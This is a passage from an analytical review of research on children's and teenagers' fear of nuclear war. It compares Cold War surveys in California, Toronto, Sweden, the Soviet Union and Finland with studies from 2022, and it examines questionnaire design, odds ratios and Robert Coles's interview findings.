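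Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 quickly brought the subject back. *Nuclear fears in US amid Russia-Ukraine war* (Fox and Fingerhut, 2022) reported a March poll in which close to half of American adults were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons. A headline in The Hill read *Americans' nuclear fears surge to highest levels since Cold War*, but proving that would require answers to the same question from both periods, like the one the Michigan team asked from 1975 on.

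The most detailed evidence about young people from those weeks comes from Czech university students. Riad, Drobov and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, gave almost 600 of them a questionnaire with items adapted from Cold War studies. Around 40 percent said the possibility of nuclear war depressed them. Those who feared it more also scored higher on standard scales of depression and anxiety, but fear was only weakly related to how often a student followed news of the war. This does not rule out the news as a cause of fear, because in Czechia that spring even students who avoided the headlines would have heard about Putin's threats from other people.

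Young people's worry about war has also persisted, at least in Germany. *Current global crises and youth mental health in Germany* reports that the share of children and adolescents who were at least moderately worried about wars of any kind rose between 2022 and 2024 and held at 70 percent in 2025, while worry about the climate, the economy and terrorism fell slightly. An ongoing war seems to have kept young people worried long after it began.

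## Nuclear war in a list of worries: California, Toronto, Sweden and the Soviet Union

Neither the Michigan surveys nor the task force could show how much teenagers worried about nuclear war compared with an exam or a sick mother. At the House hearing in September 1983, a Tufts University researcher ridiculed colleagues for stressing nuclear war and ignoring children's other worries, according to The Harvard Crimson. The paediatrician John Goldenring and the psychologist Ronald Doctor, who submitted testimony to the same hearing, had already designed a questionnaire that met this objection.

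### Twenty worries in California

In May 1983 Goldenring and Doctor questioned 913 pupils aged 11 to 19 around San Jose and Los Angeles. The pupils came from many ethnic backgrounds and mostly from middle- and lower-income families. Dawn Schell gives the order of the questions, which matters. Pupils first wrote down their three greatest worries, with no hint of what the researchers were interested in. Then they rated 20 worries, including nuclear war, from 1 (not worried) to 4 (very worried). They chose their five greatest worries from the same list and ranked them. They answered twelve direct questions about nuclear war only after that.

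The Crimson's writer thought Goldenring had buried the question about nuclear war among twenty items "in an effort to hide his agenda". He had, and hiding it was good practice. The direct questions that followed made the subject obvious, so the ratings are better evidence than the later answers.

Fifty-eight percent of the pupils said they were worried or very worried about nuclear war. Its average score of 2.69 put it third on the list, behind a parent's death and bad grades. When pupils had to choose only five worries, it rose to second, behind a parent's death. Asked directly, 33 percent said they often thought about nuclear war, and more than half expected one between the United States and the Soviet Union in their lifetime. Goldenring and Doctor repeated the study with 250 suburban pupils in southern California and got similar results. Beardslee called the findings impressive but noted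 that they came from very few school systems, all in one part of the country.

Only 9 percent of the 913 pupils listed war or nuclear war among their three greatest worries in the opening question, before anyone had mentioned the subject. Beardslee left this figure out of his review.

The same pupils, filling in the same form, therefore looked either almost untroubled by nuclear war or very troubled by it. A list can produce such a gap in two ways. It reminds pupils of a danger they weren't thinking about, and it lets them mark all twenty items "very worried". Choosing five worries removes the second effect, because a pupil who picks nuclear war must leave out another worry. Nuclear war moved up when pupils had to choose, so most of the gap probably came from the reminder. Some of it may have come from what Goldenring and Doctor put on the list, since pupils could not choose a worry that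 was not among the twenty.

A worry can be sincere even when a list prompts it. Most people would say they worry about losing a parent, though few would write it down unasked. But lists favour terrible dangers that children seldom think about. Quirk's, a magazine for market researchers, reported a poll of young Americans in which 65 percent said they were personally concerned about nuclear war and 76 percent about the kidnapping of children and teenagers. It is hard to believe that three-quarters of them often worried about kidnappers.

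### Toronto, Sweden and Chicago

In April 1984 a Toronto team led by the psychiatrist Frank Sommers put both kinds of question to 1,011 pupils aged 12 to 18. In 1981 Sommers, another campaigner, had organised the first Canadian symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war. His team asked pupils to think of their "life and future" and write down their three greatest hopes, then their three greatest worries. *Children in fear of nuclear war* (Sommers, Goldberg and colleagues, 1986) reports that 29 percent put war first among their worries and 20 percent put employment first. War was among the three worries of 51 percent. Pupils then rated a list of nine worries, and 63 percent called nuclear war a very important one, which placed it second to the death of a parent.

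In Sweden, Holmborg and Bergstrom adapted Goldenring and Doctor's questionnaire for 917 pupils aged 13 to 15, with help from a national polling institute. They cut the list to 14 worries and asked pupils to rank their top three. Forty-two percent chose nuclear war as their greatest worry, and a parent's death came second.

In Chicago, by contrast, only about a fifth of Offer's juniors had raised nuclear war or nuclear energy. The interviews were part of a long-running project on how adolescents develop, not a study of nuclear war. The juniors who brought up nuclear matters did not differ from the rest in sex, race or class.

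| Place and pupils | Question | Result for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1983; 913 aged 11–19 | Unprompted: three greatest worries | 9% named war or nuclear war |
| Same pupils | Embedded: rate 20 worries | 58% worried or very worried; third |
| Same pupils | Embedded: choose five of the 20 | Second |
| Toronto, 1984; 1,011 aged 12–18 | Unprompted: three greatest worries | 51% named war; 29% named it first |
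| Same pupils | Embedded: rate nine worries | 63% "very important"; second |
| Sweden; 917 aged 13–15 | Embedded: choose three of 14 worries | 42% put it first |
| Chicago, 1983–84; 356 juniors | Unprompted: problems facing the world | About 20% raised nuclear war or energy |

When given a list of worries, teenagers in all three places answered fairly similarly, putting nuclear war near the top along with the death of a parent. Answers to unprompted questions differed much more. Toronto pupils named war more than five times as often as Californians did. They also named it more often than the Chicago juniors, even though interviewers had asked the juniors about the world, while the Toronto pupils were thinking about their own lives.

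Chance cannot explain Toronto's 51 percent, because 55 percent named war when members of the same team gave the same questionnaire to another 1,020 pupils. The wording may account for some of the difference from California. The Toronto pupils had just written down their hopes for their "life and future", so they had the long term in mind, and Escalona had already seen how often children write about war when asked to imagine the world in ten years. Timing may also have mattered. In the eleven months between the two surveys, a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, the first American missiles arrived in Western Europe and *The Day After* went on the air. Nobody ran the two questions side by side, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from wording and how much from timing.

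Age also affects the comparison. In Toronto, 37 percent of pupils aged 12 and 13 put war first, but the share fell as pupils got older and began to worry about work. Schell found the same peak at about 12 in several studies. She cites the suggestion that children of 10 to 12 can begin to imagine the suffering of strangers and care a great deal about right and wrong, but have not yet learned to manage the distress that follows. The Swedish pupils were close to that age and the Chicago juniors were well past it, which explains part of the difference between 42 percent and a fifth.

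The Swedish results also show that worry depends little on perceived likelihood. The Swedish pupils ranked nuclear war higher than the Californians did, yet only 26 percent of them thought it would probably or definitely happen in their lifetime, compared with more than half of the Californians. In Britain in 1983, 52 percent of a representative sample aged 15 to 18 thought it quite or extremely likely.

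### Why the most worried seemed to be doing well

Goldenring and Doctor's most surprising result was that the pupils who worried most scored significantly better than their classmates on a series of statements about self-esteem and adjustment. They had also talked with their parents about nuclear war more often, and they were more hopeful that people could prevent it. In Toronto, too, the more fearful pupils were less likely to feel powerless. Among pupils aged 12 and 13, 77 percent of those who had felt no fear of nuclear war in the past month said they had no influence over the threat, compared with 35 percent of those who had felt afraid almost every day. Schell describes a third study, in which Van Hoorn and French questioned high school students, college students and other adults in northern California. They found that people who thought about nuclear war often were more likely to believe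 that they could personally help prevent it.

This fits the Michigan finding that concern went with an interest in politics. Beardslee reasonably concluded that being well informed and aware "is in no sense maladaptive".

But the pattern doesn't show that worrying about nuclear war did these pupils good, or even that it did them no harm. The studies were cross-sectional, so the confidence may have come first. A secure child can more easily think about something dreadful and admit to being afraid of it. Or growing up in a family that followed politics may have produced both the worry and the hope, as perhaps happened with Schwebel's best-informed students.

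This result could also have come from some pupils giving answers they thought adults would approve of. In California in 1983, worrying about nuclear war was respectable, so a conscientious pupil who wanted to make a good impression would say that she worried about it, was satisfied with herself and had hope for the future. Hiding the nuclear item in a list of twenty would not prevent this, because she could tell which answers adults approved of without knowing what the researchers were studying.

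If most worried pupils were lively and well adjusted, a few in real distress would hardly change the group's average score. The Toronto results give some reason to look for such a minority. About 8 percent of pupils felt afraid almost every day, and they were younger, poorer and more worried about finding work than the rest. They may have been politically alert or worried about everything, and some were probably both. Schell gave a standard anxiety questionnaire to 199 pupils in their seventh year of school in Burnaby and found that those who were more anxious in general were also more anxious about nuclear issues.

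At least one American study points the other way. Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987), in *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war*, found that among 270 Midwestern adolescents, those who felt most threatened were also the most pessimistic about both their own future and the world's. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Goldenring and Doctor sorted pupils by how much they worried. The Midwestern team was interested in whether adolescents thought a nuclear war was probable, could not be limited and could not be survived, which is closer to what the Michigan researchers called despair. If so, the two results are consistent, and the hopeful pupils in California were those who worried without being convinced that war would come. The Finnish follow-up study, which linked frequent fear to mental disorders five years later,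 is harder to reconcile with these results.

The Toronto team worried instead about the pupils who reported no fear at all. Beardslee quotes them as saying that these pupils "may also be at high risk for difficulties", because they expressed the most helplessness and took the least interest in planning their own future. This is a stronger argument than the usual appeal to psychic numbing, since the researchers had a sign of trouble besides the calm itself, but it is still weak. Sixty-two percent of all the pupils thought they could do nothing to prevent a nuclear attack. That is a sensible opinion for a thirteen-year-old, and a child who holds it may reasonably decide to think about something else. The unafraid group also contained more boys than girls, and boys may be less willing to report fear.

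Some of the other answers from Toronto should be read loosely. Sixteen percent of the pupils said they had sought counselling or advice at school about their worries over nuclear war, twice the share who felt afraid almost every day. Many of them must have meant only that they had asked a teacher a question.

### What parents and children did not tell each other

In all of these surveys, few teenagers discussed nuclear war at home. In California, 51 percent had never spoken to their parents about it and another 39 percent had done so only a few times. In Toronto, 43 percent reported no discussion of it at home, and it came up less often than unemployment or career plans. The Toronto comparison is useful because the California figure alone might show only that teenagers keep many things from their parents. In Sweden, 63 percent seldom or never talked to anyone about their worries. These young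 people learned most of what they knew about nuclear war from television.

The Swedish survey is the most informative about the effects of the silence, because the pupils underestimated how worried adults were. Only 17 percent thought adults were very worried about nuclear war, and 46 percent thought they were very little concerned. But according to Schell, polls of Swedish adults found that the share who put nuclear war among their three greatest worries was 55 percent in 1973 and 78 percent in 1982. In the survey on Vancouver Island, 45 percent of the young people did not know whether their parents were concerned.

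Children guessed at the reasons for adults' silence. Mirga reported that Ursell Austin told the House committee her schools had never mentioned nuclear weapons, and that she had wondered whether her teachers thought the subject unimportant or whether "they were afraid". A fourteen-year-old whom Schell quotes from another set of interviews said that "Mystery is the worst thing possible." Escalona, who thought children learned to face the threat by watching adults, had predicted something like this.

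The family therapist Zeitlin, whose interviews Schell summarises, brought whole families together to talk about nuclear war. The children were relieved to learn what the others thought, but the parents at first became more anxious. Schell concluded that adults who said they kept quiet to protect their children may also have been protecting themselves. Zeitlin's families had agreed to discuss the subject with a therapist, though, and children in families that would refuse might have found the conversation less of a relief.

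Pupils who discussed nuclear war more at home worried more about it, in Toronto and California as in Wrightsman's study twenty years earlier. They also felt less powerless. The surveys do not show that talking reduces worry, but most of the researchers recommended it anyway, and Richter argued that vague hints are harder on a child than clear information. That may well be right, but almost nobody tested it. *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, a review of the whole literature, found only a few studies that looked at the family.

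### Soviet and American teenagers

In 1983 Eric Chivian and other American researchers, including Mack, Goldenring and Doctor, worked with Soviet physicians to give a version of the California questionnaire to children at two summer camps in the Soviet Union. The camps were run by the Pioneers, the official organisation for Soviet children. One served families who worked at a domestic airport, and the other, Orlyonok, took children the authorities had chosen for their schoolwork, sport or good citizenship. The team interviewed about 50 children, individually or in groups, and 293 filled in the questionnaire. The researchers compared them with 200 American children. The children were aged 9 to 17.

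Soviet children rated nuclear war the most disturbing item on the list, giving it an average of 3.86 out of 4. Beardslee reports that almost 90 percent found the prospect disturbing or very disturbing, while Schell puts the figure at close to 99 percent. If the average is right, Schell's figure must be more accurate, because the average could not have exceeded 3.8 if one child in ten had chosen either of the two lowest ratings.

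Yet the Soviet children were more optimistic. Fewer of them expected a nuclear war in their lifetime, and according to Beardslee, 75 percent felt positive about the possibility of preventing one, compared with 25 percent of the Americans. Schell reports that 91 percent of the Soviet children thought nuclear war preventable, though perhaps in answer to a different question. They had little faith in civil defence, however, and were less likely than the Americans to think their families would survive a war. They had also learned the facts earlier, knew them in more detail and talked about them more at home. They were therefore frightened, well informed and hopeful, like the most worried pupils in California.

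The comparison is less solid than it looks, partly because of language. The Soviet children's scale ran from "does not bother me" to "very disturbing", whereas the original California scale asked how worried pupils were. A child can find the idea of nuclear war very disturbing and still go months without worrying about it. In the interviews, the Americans relied on an interpreter who whispered the answers in English, and they later had to dub a new translation onto the tapes because the whispering was inaudible. Beardslee thought that quantitative comparisons across languages and cultures could only suggest hypotheses.

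The Soviet children also gave higher ratings on average across all the worries, 2.71 against the Americans' 2.49. Schell inferred that people who worry more in general worry more about nuclear war. That may be true, but two national averages can't show whether the same children gave high ratings to both. The Soviet children may have been more willing to choose high ratings. That would explain some of the gap over nuclear war, but probably not most of it, because their score of 3.86 for nuclear war is far above their own average. Beardslee's summary, in which the Soviets worried about world problems and the Americans about private ones, is also too simple, since the Soviet children were more disturbed than the Americans about their parents' divorcing and about not being liked.

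The Soviet children's optimism is harder to interpret. Nearly all of them had taken part in state-organised peace activities, and Soviet television had been presenting the United States largely through the nuclear threat, as the historian Tarbeev (2025) describes in *The role of the nuclear threat in constructing the image*. A child who had been to the rallies and watched the broadcasts knew the approved answers, that nuclear war was terrible and that people working for peace could stop it. Telling a foreign visitor that war was unavoidable would have come close to saying that the government's peace policy was failing. Orlyonok was also an awkward place to look for candour. *Cold War Soviets*, a history website and not a strong source, calls it a showcase for the elite meant to impress foreigners, and the children there owed their places partly to good citizenship. In the group interviews,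 each child also heard the others' answers.

The Soviet children had little trust in their own state's civil defence programme, an answer that is hard to put down to politeness. Official teaching may explain much of the size of the Soviet-American difference, but children in other countries were both fearful and hopeful without it. In Sweden, where nuclear war topped the list of worries, three-quarters of the pupils believed that various actions could help to prevent it.

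The American figure of a quarter is low, and it needs as much explaining as the Soviet one. The Toronto answers suggest one reason. Pupils there thought that neither they nor their parents had much influence over nuclear war, while 59 percent thought they could affect their own job prospects. Adults had barely discussed the threat with most North American teenagers and had given them nothing to do about it. Soviet adults had discussed it with children and given them peace activities, to serve the state's interests. Escalona's theory would predict that this made the children more hopeful, whether or not the activities affected the arms race.

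Chivian and new colleagues published a larger comparison of teenagers in the two countries in 1988. Again the Soviet teenagers were more worried about nuclear war and more hopeful that it could be prevented, so the first result was probably not peculiar to the 293 children at two summer camps. The larger study still could not show whether the Soviet teenagers were sincerely hopeful or reciting the official view of peace, which Soviet schools also taught. A researcher could have tried to find out by checking whether the Soviet children who had done the most peace work were the most hopeful, but nearly all of them had done some, which left few children for comparison.

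## Fear and mental health: the Finnish studies

The surveys in California and Toronto recorded fear and adjustment on the same day, so they could not show whether fear of nuclear war did young people any harm. Finnish researchers got further, with a national survey of teenagers' fears in 1983 and a smaller study, begun in 1990, that followed up several hundred young people five years later to see how they were doing.

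### A health survey with a question about fears

In 1983 Tytti Solantaus and her colleagues added questions about war to a national survey of health habits. They mailed out a 108-item questionnaire, and 6,851 Finns aged 12 to 18 returned it, a response rate of 81 percent. Most of the items concerned family, school, exercise and health, including physical complaints that stress can cause. Respondents wrote down their three main hopes for their own lives and futures and their three main fears, then answered eight set questions about war.

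Eighty-one percent listed war among their three fears, far more than listed any other fear. The response rate was also 81 percent, by coincidence, so even if none of the teenagers who didn't reply had feared war, the share would still have been about two thirds. These respondents also had less reason to please the researchers than the task force's pupils, because the form was about health and reached them at home. A parent may have seen their answers, however.

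The North American figures were much lower, even in Toronto, where about half of the pupils had named war unprompted. The Toronto team sorted the written answers using Solantaus's categories, so differences in sorting probably don't explain the gap. Geography and history may explain it, since Finland had a long border with the Soviet Union and had fought two wars against it between 1939 and 1944. The 81 percent covers war of any kind, so some of these teenagers may have been thinking of a war like their grandparents' rather than a nuclear one.

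Their most common hope was for work, and only about a third hoped for peace. Solantaus found this paradoxical and suggested that peace might be an empty idea to young people, meaning little more than the absence of war. A simpler explanation is that people asked about their hopes for their own lives tend to choose things they can work towards, such as a job, while people asked about their fears tend to name the worst thing they can think of. If so, the 81 percent figure shows what young Finns dreaded most, but it is little evidence of how much time they spent dreading it.

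The result most relevant to harm is that only "a small group" said the threat of war affected their daily functioning, though Beardslee gives no number. By their own account, most of the teenagers feared war but few found that it disrupted their lives. They may have misjudged this, since a teenager who sleeps badly because of fear can easily blame something else.

Girls reacted more strongly than boys. Solantaus speculated that boys learn to see only the positive side of combat. Teenagers of every social class thought about war. As in Toronto, those who were confident they could help prevent it feared it more than those who saw no chance of change.

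### Ten schools on the eve of the Gulf War

In 1986, Beardslee called for studies that followed young people over time. Kari Poikolainen, of the Finnish Foundation for Alcohol Studies, and four colleagues knew of no earlier ones when they published *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* in 2004. Their study began with a questionnaire that 1,518 students, with an average age of nearly 17, filled in during class between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991. The students came from five high schools in Helsinki and five in Jyväskylä. Iraq was occupying Kuwait at the time, and the war to drive it out began within a day of the last students' answers.

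One question was how often the student had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks, with six options from "not at all" to "daily". Other questions covered things that can raise or lower the risk of mental illness, such as low mood, self-esteem and recent good and bad events. The researchers also measured *trait anxiety*, a person's general tendency to feel anxious, and used 72 statements to assess *defence styles*, people's habitual ways of dealing with unwelcome feelings. The styles that psychiatrists call immature include denial and attributing one's own feelings to other people.

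Of the 1,493 respondents, 709 (47 percent) agreed to give their names and addresses so that the researchers could follow them up. In 1995, 92 percent of those still eligible answered a second questionnaire. The researchers excluded 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier and two whose answers were incomplete, leaving 626, of whom 400 were women.

The second questionnaire included the General Health Questionnaire, a well-tested scale that covers strain, depression, lost sleep, lack of confidence and similar problems over the past month. The researchers counted anyone who reported five or more of the 36 symptoms as probably having a common mental disorder, usually depression or anxiety. Thirty-one percent of the sample reached that threshold, but this is a screening result, not a diagnosis, and some of them will just have had a bad month.

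### What the odds ratio means

| Fear of nuclear war, 1990–91 | People | Probable cases, 1995 | Share | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 63 | 24% | 1 | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 72 | 32% | 1.51 | 1.35 (0.88–2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 59 | 42% | 2.27 | 2.01 (1.26–3.21) |

The odds of becoming a case are the number of people who became cases divided by the number who did not. Of the 141 students who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 59 were probable cases five years later and 82 were not, so the odds were 59/82, or 0.72. Of the 262 who had never feared it, 63 were probable cases and 199 were not, so the odds were 63/199, or 0.32. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.27.

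The frequently afraid were 1.74 times as likely to become cases, with a risk of 42 percent against 24 percent. The figure of 2.27 is an odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of the risks when an outcome is rare but noticeably larger when the outcome is as common as this one. The paper describes the result as a "2-fold risk", which overstates the difference if taken literally.

Some of the gap arose because the students who were often afraid were also more anxious people. The researchers therefore estimated the odds ratio between students with similar trait anxiety and similar use of immature defences, and got 2.01 (the abstract gives 2.05). If students who never feared nuclear war have a 24 percent risk, an odds ratio of 2.01 implies a risk of about 39 percent for those who feared it weekly. The 95 percent interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about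 29 to 50 percent. For students who were afraid less than once a week, the interval for the odds ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference in risk, so the study can't show that occasional fear mattered.

If the 141 most frightened students had become cases at the same rate as the unafraid, 34 of them would have become cases anyway. Even if fear caused all the other cases among them, it would account for 25 of the 194 cases in the sample.

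### A cause of illness, or a sign of vulnerability

The paper's title states that fear increases the risk of mental disorder. In their more cautious conclusion, Poikolainen and his colleagues write that fear of nuclear war may help cause disorder, or may be a sign of an underlying vulnerability that produces both the fear and the illness.

Several features of the data fit the explanation that the fearful students were already vulnerable. Trait anxiety predicted later trouble much better than fear of nuclear war did. Of the 143 most anxious students, 51 percent were probable cases in 1995, against 13 percent of the 193 least anxious. An anxious teenager is likely to fear nuclear war along with much else, and Schell had found this pattern among twelve-year-olds in Burnaby. The Finnish researchers replied that little confounding seemed to remain, because adjusting for anxiety and defence style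 barely changed the odds ratio. That is too confident, because the adjustment removes only what the questionnaire measured, and a scale filled in once at sixteen measures temperament only roughly. The analysis also included no measure of other fears. Students who were afraid every week of illness or of a parent's death might have had just as much trouble later, in which case the nuclear threat itself would not be the important part.

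It's also not certain that the fear came before the illness. The researchers didn't give the General Health Questionnaire in 1990, and they excluded only students who had already used mental health services, though many unhappy teenagers never see a professional. The questions about low mood and bodily symptoms should have picked up some of those who were already unwell, but probably not all.

The low rate of consent makes it risky to apply the percentages to all Finnish teenagers, but it casts less doubt on the odds ratio. Students who stayed anonymous resembled those who consented on most of the measures the researchers compared, though they reported slightly fewer bodily symptoms. The published comparison oddly leaves out fear of nuclear war. Still, selective consent could have created the link only if frightened students who would later fall ill were especially willing or unwilling to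 sign, and it is hard to see why they would have been.

A harder problem is that students' answers to the single question about fear depended partly on the date. Poikolainen (1998), in *Increasing Fear of Nuclear-War Among Adolescents*, compared the 1,137 students who answered in December with the 336 who answered on 15 and 16 January. The January group had feared nuclear war more often, and the increase was larger among girls. A weekly fear in mid-January may therefore have reflected the news more than the student. This kind of noise usually makes a real link look weaker. If fear is only a sign of vulnerability, answers given in the calmer weeks of December should predict illness better than those given when war was hours away. The follow-up paper doesn't report this comparison, which would have been weak with so few students questioned in January.

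By December 1990 the Cold War was also nearly over. The Berlin Wall had been open for a year, and worry about nuclear war among American high school seniors had been falling since 1986. But 23 percent of the Finnish sample feared nuclear war at least weekly, close to the 24 percent Beardslee reports for Toronto in 1984. Weekly fear was evidently not rare on the eve of the Gulf War, at least in Finland. This matters because if most people had dropped the fear, those who kept it might have been unusual, and their later troubles might have been a poor guide to those of teenagers who were afraid in 1983, when the fear was widespread.

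The link between fear and later disorder did not differ between girls and boys. Girls were twice as likely as boys to have feared nuclear war every week (27.5 percent against 13.7 percent), and more of them were probable cases in 1995. But sex predicted little once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

Poikolainen and his colleagues advised doctors to ask patients about such fears, to judge the risks realistically and to point out that the media tend to exaggerate them. Psychiatrists in the 1980s had also wanted adults to listen to frightened children, but many hoped that listening would make the adults more worried about the weapons.

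### Newcomb's questionnaire

In the United States, the psychologist Michael Newcomb had reported a link between nuclear fears and poor mental health in 1986. He asked 722 young adults whether they agreed or disagreed with each of the 15 items in his Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire. The answers formed four scales, which he called nuclear concern, nuclear support, fear of the future and nuclear denial. Young adults with more of what Newcomb called nuclear anxiety were more depressed, used more drugs and were less satisfied with life.

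A score on Newcomb's questionnaire mixes worry with perceived likelihood, political opinion and low mood. The items cover the safety and value for money of nuclear power stations, the chance of war within ten years, and reluctance to bring up a child under the nuclear threat. One item is about whether the threat makes the respondent feel depressed. Depressed people are more likely to agree with that whatever they think of nuclear weapons, so part of the link with depression is built into the questionnaire. Ćudina, Živković and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of Anxiety Due to Nuclear War Threat Scale*, reviewed the available instruments before writing their own, and did not class Newcomb's as a measure of anxiety.

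For *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, Rabow, Hernandez and Newcomb (1990) gave the questionnaire to 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and the answers fell into the same groups in all three countries. Women reported more concern and more fear for the future than men. The matching groups show that students in different countries understood the items in much the same way, but not that the items measure distress.

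The link with drug use could also have several explanations. Frightened young adults may take drugs to forget, heavy drug use can make the future look bleak, and people who are already unhappy may both turn to drugs and expect the worst. The Finnish study avoids some of these difficulties because the researchers asked students only how often they had been afraid, and measured the outcome five years later.

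### Tizard's argument

Barbara Tizard, a British psychologist, argued in 1989 that worrying about nuclear war goes with positive aspects of mental health. Some evidence supported her, since the most worried pupils in California were better adjusted than their classmates, and concern about nuclear war among American seniors was almost unrelated to despair. But in *Problematic Aspects of Nuclear Education*, she questioned the common assumption that teachers should arouse a suitable level of concern about the weapons. Wilkins and Lewis (1993), who studied 3,556 secondary school pupils in *Sex and drugs and nuclear war*, noted that researchers were still divided over what teenagers' nuclear fears meant.

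The Finnish data support Tizard only partly, at best. Most of the students who reported any fear had been afraid less than once a week, and the study found no clear harm among them. But they did slightly worse than students who never thought of nuclear war with fear (32 percent were probable cases, against 24 percent), when they should have done better if worry went with good mental health in this sample. After adjustment, chance could explain the difference.

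Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. The General Health Questionnaire counts symptoms and does not measure interest in politics or the belief that citizens can change things. A student can have both and still sleep badly. Poikolainen's earlier paper gives a little support to each side. Students who had more frequent fears of nuclear war spent more time reading newspapers and reported more good events in their lives, which is roughly what Tizard would expect. Among boys, however, the more fearful had lower self-esteem, the opposite of the result in California.

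How often young people are afraid matters too. A student who has been afraid several times in the past month has a more persistent problem than one who ticks "very worried" on a list. Tizard could be right about the larger group of worriers even if a smaller group of frequently frightened teenagers was at risk.

### Germany and the Czech Republic in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, researchers again measured fear and mental health together, this time with standard clinical scales. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults aged 18 to 74 from 15 to 21 March, about three weeks into the war. The sample matched the population by age, sex and region. Respondents rated their fear of a nuclear war from 0 to 4. Each extra point was associated with 22 percent higher odds of probable depression and 54 percent higher odds of probable anxiety,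 after the researchers adjusted for health, income-related circumstances such as employment, and habits such as smoking.

Fear of a conventional war had almost the same links with depression and anxiety, and most people who feared one kind of war also feared the other. The German results therefore give no reason to think that fear of nuclear war is especially harmful.

Hajek's team also added a measure of anxiety about the coronavirus, to see whether they were picking out people who worried about everything. The Finnish study could not make this check. With the measure added, the link between fear of nuclear war and depression fell from 22 to 14 percent per point, and the link with anxiety fell from 54 to 47. General worry explained some of the association, but most of the link with anxiety remained.

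Rates of probable depression and anxiety had risen less than the fears might suggest. In a comparable survey of German adults in the late summer of 2021, 20 percent had probable depression and 13.4 percent had probable anxiety. In March 2022, after war in Europe and threats of nuclear attack had been added to the pandemic, the figures were 23.1 and 16 percent. Hajek and colleagues also cite work by Boehnke and Schwartz from the 1990s, who found that students with more fear of war had higher trait anxiety but no worse mental health.

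The Czech study, *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, is closer to the Finnish one in the age of its respondents but weaker in design. The researchers recruited students through a university's social media accounts and student unions, which probably attracted those who already cared about the subject. Thirty-six percent had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety, more than twice the share of German adults above the same threshold. The students' youth and the way they were recruited may explain much of that difference. Those who said they often felt depressed about the possibility of nuclear war averaged 9.8 out of 21 on the anxiety scale, compared with 6.1 for those who did not. That question has the same fault as Newcomb's item about depression.

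Students who thought a nuclear war in their lifetime was very likely had more symptoms of depression than those who disagreed, scoring 9.9 out of 27 against 7.2. Despair had likewise been linked to low mood among the American seniors. Both 2022 surveys measured people only once, so depression may have caused the fear. Neither covered schoolchildren, and Hajek and colleagues said adolescents still needed study.

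## Robert Coles's interviews and the charge that adults were frightening children

The Finnish and German researchers who linked fear of nuclear war to depression assumed that the fear people reported was their own. But in the United States in the mid-1980s, several critics suspected that psychiatrists and teachers who campaigned against nuclear weapons were exaggerating children's fears or causing them. Robert Coles, the most prominent of these critics, was himself a Harvard psychiatrist.

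### Thirty conversations with one child

Coles had been interviewing children since the early 1960s, when he studied school desegregation in the South. According to the biographical note to his Tanner lecture, his *Children of Crisis* books won a Pulitzer Prize, and he was a contributing editor of The New Republic, a mostly liberal magazine. This background made it hard for his colleagues to dismiss him as a supporter of the arms race.

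In the summer of 1984, Coles gave a speech drawn from a chapter of his next book at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He questioned whether children felt the terror that other psychiatrists described. The Harvard Crimson reported that over several years he had interviewed about 100 children, of all ages and backgrounds, 25 to 30 times each. He had also talked to another 200 about five times each, and to some 35 teachers. That makes at least 3,500 conversations with children, compared with 31 held by the Boston team that included Beardslee and Mack.

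Coles wanted to learn the "comparative significance" of the bomb in a child's life, meaning how much it mattered compared with everything else. He thought questionnaires could not show why one child worried long and hard while another was indifferent. He scorned reporters and social scientists who questioned children the morning after a television drama about nuclear war and believed them when they said they were frightened. He told the scientists that these interviewers should have asked which children were frightened, where they lived and "who doesn't give a damn about the nuclear bomb?"

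Coles concluded that children's fear of nuclear war depended mainly on class. Pueblo children in New Mexico were more interested in their doubts about the "Anglo World" than in nuclear weapons. Black children in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked about drugs, drink and the prospect of never having a job. According to Beardslee's summary of Coles's published chapter, the children who worried deeply were largely, if not entirely, upper-class children whose parents belonged to the antinuclear movement.

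Readers differed over how much fear Coles had found. Rebecca Onion wrote in The Appendix that he found very little, while the Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The Moral Life of Children* thought that preteens' "very real fears" of the bomb came through in the conversations. Both could be right if the fear was strong in a few children and rare among the rest. Coles also wondered whether some children were only pretending to be worried, and observed that the worried ones carried on with their usual activities. That is weak evidence of pretence, because some of the Boston teenagers had expected no future and still made plans for it, and adults with serious worries usually keep going to work.

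### Was it a worry of the well-off?

Beardslee praised Coles's descriptions but complained that the chapter did not say how Coles had chosen the children, how many he had interviewed, how many of those he had written about, or what he had told them the interviews were for. The figures in the Crimson fill one of these gaps. The most important omission is how he chose the children, because his conclusion compares groups. If he met the richer children through parents active in the peace movement, and the poorer ones through schools or clinics, he would have found the pattern he reported even if class made no difference. He also can't have known more than a few dozen children of any one kind well, since the 100 were spread over all ages and backgrounds.

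Beardslee also cited the Michigan survey of high school seniors. In 1982, 46 percent of black seniors and 34 percent of white seniors agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of mankind in their lifetime. Seniors who did not plan to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who did. College students tend to come from families of higher social status, so Beardslee took these answers as strong evidence that concern about the fate of the world was not confined to one class.

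These figures measure perceived likelihood, however, and Coles was talking about worry. A teenager can agree that mankind will probably be annihilated and still worry more about finding work. Diamond and Bachman had found in the same surveys that concern about nuclear war and despair about it were almost unrelated, and that despair was associated with dissatisfaction with life in general. That kind of despair would fit Coles's Roxbury children quite well. Beardslee made the more relevant point that seniors of different social classes worried about national problems to much the same degree, but he gave no numbers. The Michigan sample also left out teenagers who had dropped out of school, including many of the poorest.

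Other surveys recorded differences by class too, though they asked different questions.

| Survey | What the researchers asked | Result by class or race |
|---|---|---|
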